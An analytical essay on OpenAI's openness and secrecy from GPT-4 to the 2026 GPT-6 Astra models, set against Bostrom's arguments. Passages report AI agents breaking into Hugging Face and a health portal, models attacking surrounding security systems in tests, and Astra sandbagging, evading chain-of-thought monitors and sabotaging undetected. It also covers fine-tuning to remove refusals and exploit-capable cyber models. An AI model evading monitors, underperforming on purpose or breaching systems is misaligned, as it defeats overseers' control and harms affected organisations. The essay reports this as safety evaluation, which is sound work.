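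Critics suggested a legal motive as well. OpenAI had trained its earlier models on text from the web, much of it under copyright, and a detailed list of sources would have helped anyone who wanted to sue. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Researchers also complained that they could not judge where a model was likely to be biased or unreliable without knowing what it was trained on. For example, a hospital that wanted to use GPT-4 to summarise patients' notes could test the summaries but could not find out whether the model had been trained on similar notes.

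OpenAI was much more open about the model's dangers. Its system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, described how more than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4, gave examples of harmful answers from early versions and explained how OpenAI had reduced them. It also discussed "acceleration risk", the danger that releasing GPT-4 would speed up the AI race and lower safety standards. OpenAI had asked forecasters how to limit this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would help. OpenAI released GPT-4 without this further delay, about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022.

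Of these releases, GPT-4 came closest to Bostrom's argument about competition. OpenAI recognised that its behaviour could make the race more dangerous, and GPT-4 then led Epoch AI's index for about a year. Secrecy about the method may have contributed to that lead. But Bostrom valued a lead because a developer could use it to slow down, and OpenAI used much of the year to sell GPT-4 and build products around it. The months of testing before release are better evidence of caution than the lead.

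The secrecy also had the drawback that Bostrom expected, since outsiders could query GPT-4 through the service but could not examine its weights or repeat its training. Sutskever agreed that it would be good if more people studied such models, and said this was why OpenAI gave some academic institutions special access. OpenAI chose the institutions itself, as it had with GPT-2.

### The open models of 2025

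OpenAI released no open-weight language model for more than five years after GPT-2, although it published the weights of some other systems, including its speech recogniser Whisper. The pressure to change increased in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model. Later that month, Altman wrote in an online discussion that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, according to the law paper *Unbundling AI Openness*. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that a new strategy was not the company's highest priority.

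OpenAI announced its plan for an open model at the end of March. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the commercial reasons given by OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Start-ups and other customers wanted to adapt models to special tasks, run them on their own machines and keep full control of their data. For example, a bank that is not allowed to send its records to another company cannot use ChatGPT to process them, but it can use a model it has downloaded.

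In July the company postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. Altman explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. On 5 August OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to Jackson (2025) in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*, the larger model performed about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini and ran on a single data-centre chip, while the smaller one could run on a laptop.

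Both models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The licence also grants rights to any OpenAI patents that a user would need, so in this case OpenAI kept its 2015 promise to share its patents. It is less restrictive than the licence for Llama 2. OpenAI still withheld the training data and training code. It wrote that it had refined the models by a process similar to the one for o4-mini, but didn't describe the process in enough detail for a reader to reproduce it.

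### Testing an open model as an attacker would

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it stopped refusing them. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another on hacking exercises in which the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations.

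Even after this training, the models did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Other open models already had similar biological abilities, and OpenAI decided the release was safe enough.

This is a much better test than asking the finished model harmful questions, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals. Few criminals could match OpenAI's computing power or its knowledge of the model, so the result probably overstated what most attackers could do in August 2025. But the weights will remain available, and an attacker in 2028 could try training methods and search tools that did not exist when OpenAI ran its test.

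Altman's public reason for the release was to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune, 2025), which resembles the promises of 2015. He also said he wanted the world to build on American technology and democratic values, and he later told CNBC that the prospect of the world running mostly on Chinese open models instead had weighed heavily in the decision.

A closed competitor has selfish reasons to release an open model. Developers who learn to use it may later pay for a stronger one, and a free model makes it harder for rivals to charge for weaker ones. OpenAI also gave up little of its lead, because it released its new flagship, GPT-5, two days later and kept that model's weights private. In Bostrom's terms, the open models brought near-term benefits without giving away OpenAI's best work, and publishing the tests shared a safety method that other developers could copy.

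OpenAI also showed users the open models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It mostly hid this reasoning in its closed models. It had avoided training the open models to make their reasoning look harmless, so that researchers could use it to look for deception. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, another pair of open models, which check text against a safety policy the user supplies. Bostrom would have had little reason to oppose this release, since these were again safety tools.

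### GPT-6 Astra and access by degrees

On 7 August 2026, before releasing its model Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in the model. Three weeks later it confirmed that rating, its highest, for the first time. A model is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

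OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious flaws in Google's V8 browser software that had only recently become public, to make sure it wasn't repeating attacks from its training. Astra exploited them far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer.

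OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the public version refuses advanced security tasks, even writing a proof-of-concept exploit (a harmless attack that shows a flaw is real). OpenAI kept those functions for a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak Blue, one of two programmes for approved security workers that it had introduced in August.

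A company can divide access in this way only if it keeps the weights. OpenAI could only release or withhold each version of GPT-2, but it could let a novelist use Astra to edit a chapter and prevent the same person from using it to attack a bank. The separation is imperfect. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of defenders.

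The framework that Shevlane and Dafoe developed at Oxford supports the restriction better than Bostrom's paper does. Astra's hacking functions would most help attackers who could use a working exploit but could not have found one. Defenders can benefit from them too if they get them first and have time to repair their systems. Keeping the functions from ordinary customers costs OpenAI some sales, so commercial motives explain this restriction less well than they explain the secrecy about GPT-4.

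In November OpenAI went further and released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the programme for authorised attacks such as penetration tests. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. It also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had reported 304 critical Linux findings to Linux's maintainers, with proposed repairs. A criminal group that received the model on the same day could have searched for the same flaws before anyone repaired them.

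OpenAI also mentioned a growing number of attempts to distill its models, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Controls that stop criminals from questioning a model thousands of times can stop competitors too, so OpenAI had both safety and business reasons to adopt them. It was under considerable commercial pressure. It was in a price war with Anthropic, which earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

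OpenAI shelved the next version of Astra that autumn, but on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Inc. Russia, both models reached the Critical level in hacking, and OpenAI tightened its restrictions on security requests and cut Astra's price by 20%. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was its first public model with a High rating for its ability to help improve AI. That capability is the most relevant to Bostrom's race, since an AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen a leader's advantage.

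### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra's safety

OpenAI published much about Astra's weaknesses as well as its strengths. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With its usual safeguards switched off, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Other developers can build similar tests from OpenAI's description.

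OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers told it to hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, the monitors did not detect it, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this behavior when it instructed Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. But these monitors are one of the main safeguards on models that work for long periods without supervision, so other companies had good reason to want the information.

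OpenAI described what it had tested and what it found, which is the kind of openness about safety that Bostrom favoured. But it explained only in general terms how it had made Astra better behaved, so a rival could learn that better training was possible, but not how to do it. Publishing the method might have helped with safety everywhere, but it might also have made competing products more reliable and easier to sell.

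OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 contains no open-weight model. GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2, released later that November, are available only through OpenAI's services. By December 2026 OpenAI had apparently not replaced gpt-oss-120b with a newer general-purpose open model, although Chinese companies, and Meta with Muse Glimmer, had released several during the year. OpenAI's return to releasing open weights in 2025 therefore did not become a lasting policy.

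### Secrecy about OpenAI itself

OpenAI also became more secretive about how it was run. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. He returned within a week, and most of the directors left. OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate, but published only a summary of the firm's report, in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and Altman was fit to lead the company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

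For years OpenAI told the US tax authorities that anyone could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. In January 2024 *Wired* reported that when the magazine asked for them, OpenAI refused and provided only a financial statement with much of the detail missing. The documents might have shown whether the board's powers had changed after Altman's return.

The most serious complaint concerned OpenAI's own staff. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned, which for some people was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, left without signing and expected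 to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading closely, but employees could not have known that the threat was empty. Within days OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements and promised not to take back anyone's vested equity.

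The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public. They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They asked the companies to end agreements that barred criticism over risks and to let employees report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected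 employees' right to make such reports.

Similar complaints continued in 2026. Gulf News reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for being slow to disclose that its agents had entered a public health portal in June. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, but it could decide, at least at first, when to disclose the Australian incident.

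Commercial confidentiality can explain why a company hides the terms of an investment, but a contract that forbids people to mention its existence is much harder to defend. Concerns about misuse do not justify it, because knowing that OpenAI silenced its former staff would not help anyone build a weapon.

### The decisions compared

The table scores OpenAI's openness at each release on the categories in Bostrom's paper, with a separate column for model weights, which he did not discuss. The scores are judgements. The goals and governance scores describe how open the company was around the time of each release, since most releases reveal little about how it is run.

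| Decision | Code and science | Weights | Safety methods | Capabilities | Goals and governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's verdict | Open early, perhaps closed late | None | Open | Mixed | Generally open |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Partly open | Open after nine months | Mostly open | Open | Mostly open |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Mostly open | Closed | Partly open | Open | Partly open |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Closed | Closed | Partly open | Mostly open | Mostly closed |
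| gpt-oss (2025) | Partly open | Open | Mostly open | Open | Partly open |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Closed | Closed | Partly open | Mostly open | Partly open |

OpenAI matched Bostrom's pattern most closely on code and science, sharing most of its methods while its models were weak and stopping as they became powerful. But the sharpest change came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when Sutskever considered competition a stronger reason than safety to withhold details, so the timing fits the growth of OpenAI's business at least as well as the approach of superintelligence. The gpt-oss models also fit the pattern, because OpenAI published their finished weights but withheld the information that would most help a rival build the next model.

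OpenAI also kept sharing a fair amount about safety. The tests on gpt-oss and the unflattering results on Astra are more useful to other developers than the reports on GPT-2, which mostly concerned fake text. But OpenAI has published more about its results than about its methods, and Bostrom's verdict covered both. In 2024 OpenAI researchers complained that they could not speak freely about risks, so it is difficult to know what the published results leave out.

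OpenAI was more open about capabilities than Bostrom's mixed verdict called for. In slides from January that year, Bostrom (2017) even put capability in brackets when he listed the types of openness. A company that sells a model has to advertise what it can do, so this openness need not have been for the public's benefit. The August 2026 warning about Astra is a partial exception, because it came almost a month before customers could buy the model and helped governments and security teams see what to prepare for, although it also revealed OpenAI's progress to competitors.

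OpenAI departed most clearly from Bostrom's analysis on openness about goals and governance. Bostrom judged openness about goals plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations, and his reasons for closing code late in the race do not apply to it. Publishing the rules for dismissing a chief executive or letting former staff speak would not have shortened OpenAI's technical lead, and might have made rivals and the public more willing to trust the company with that lead.
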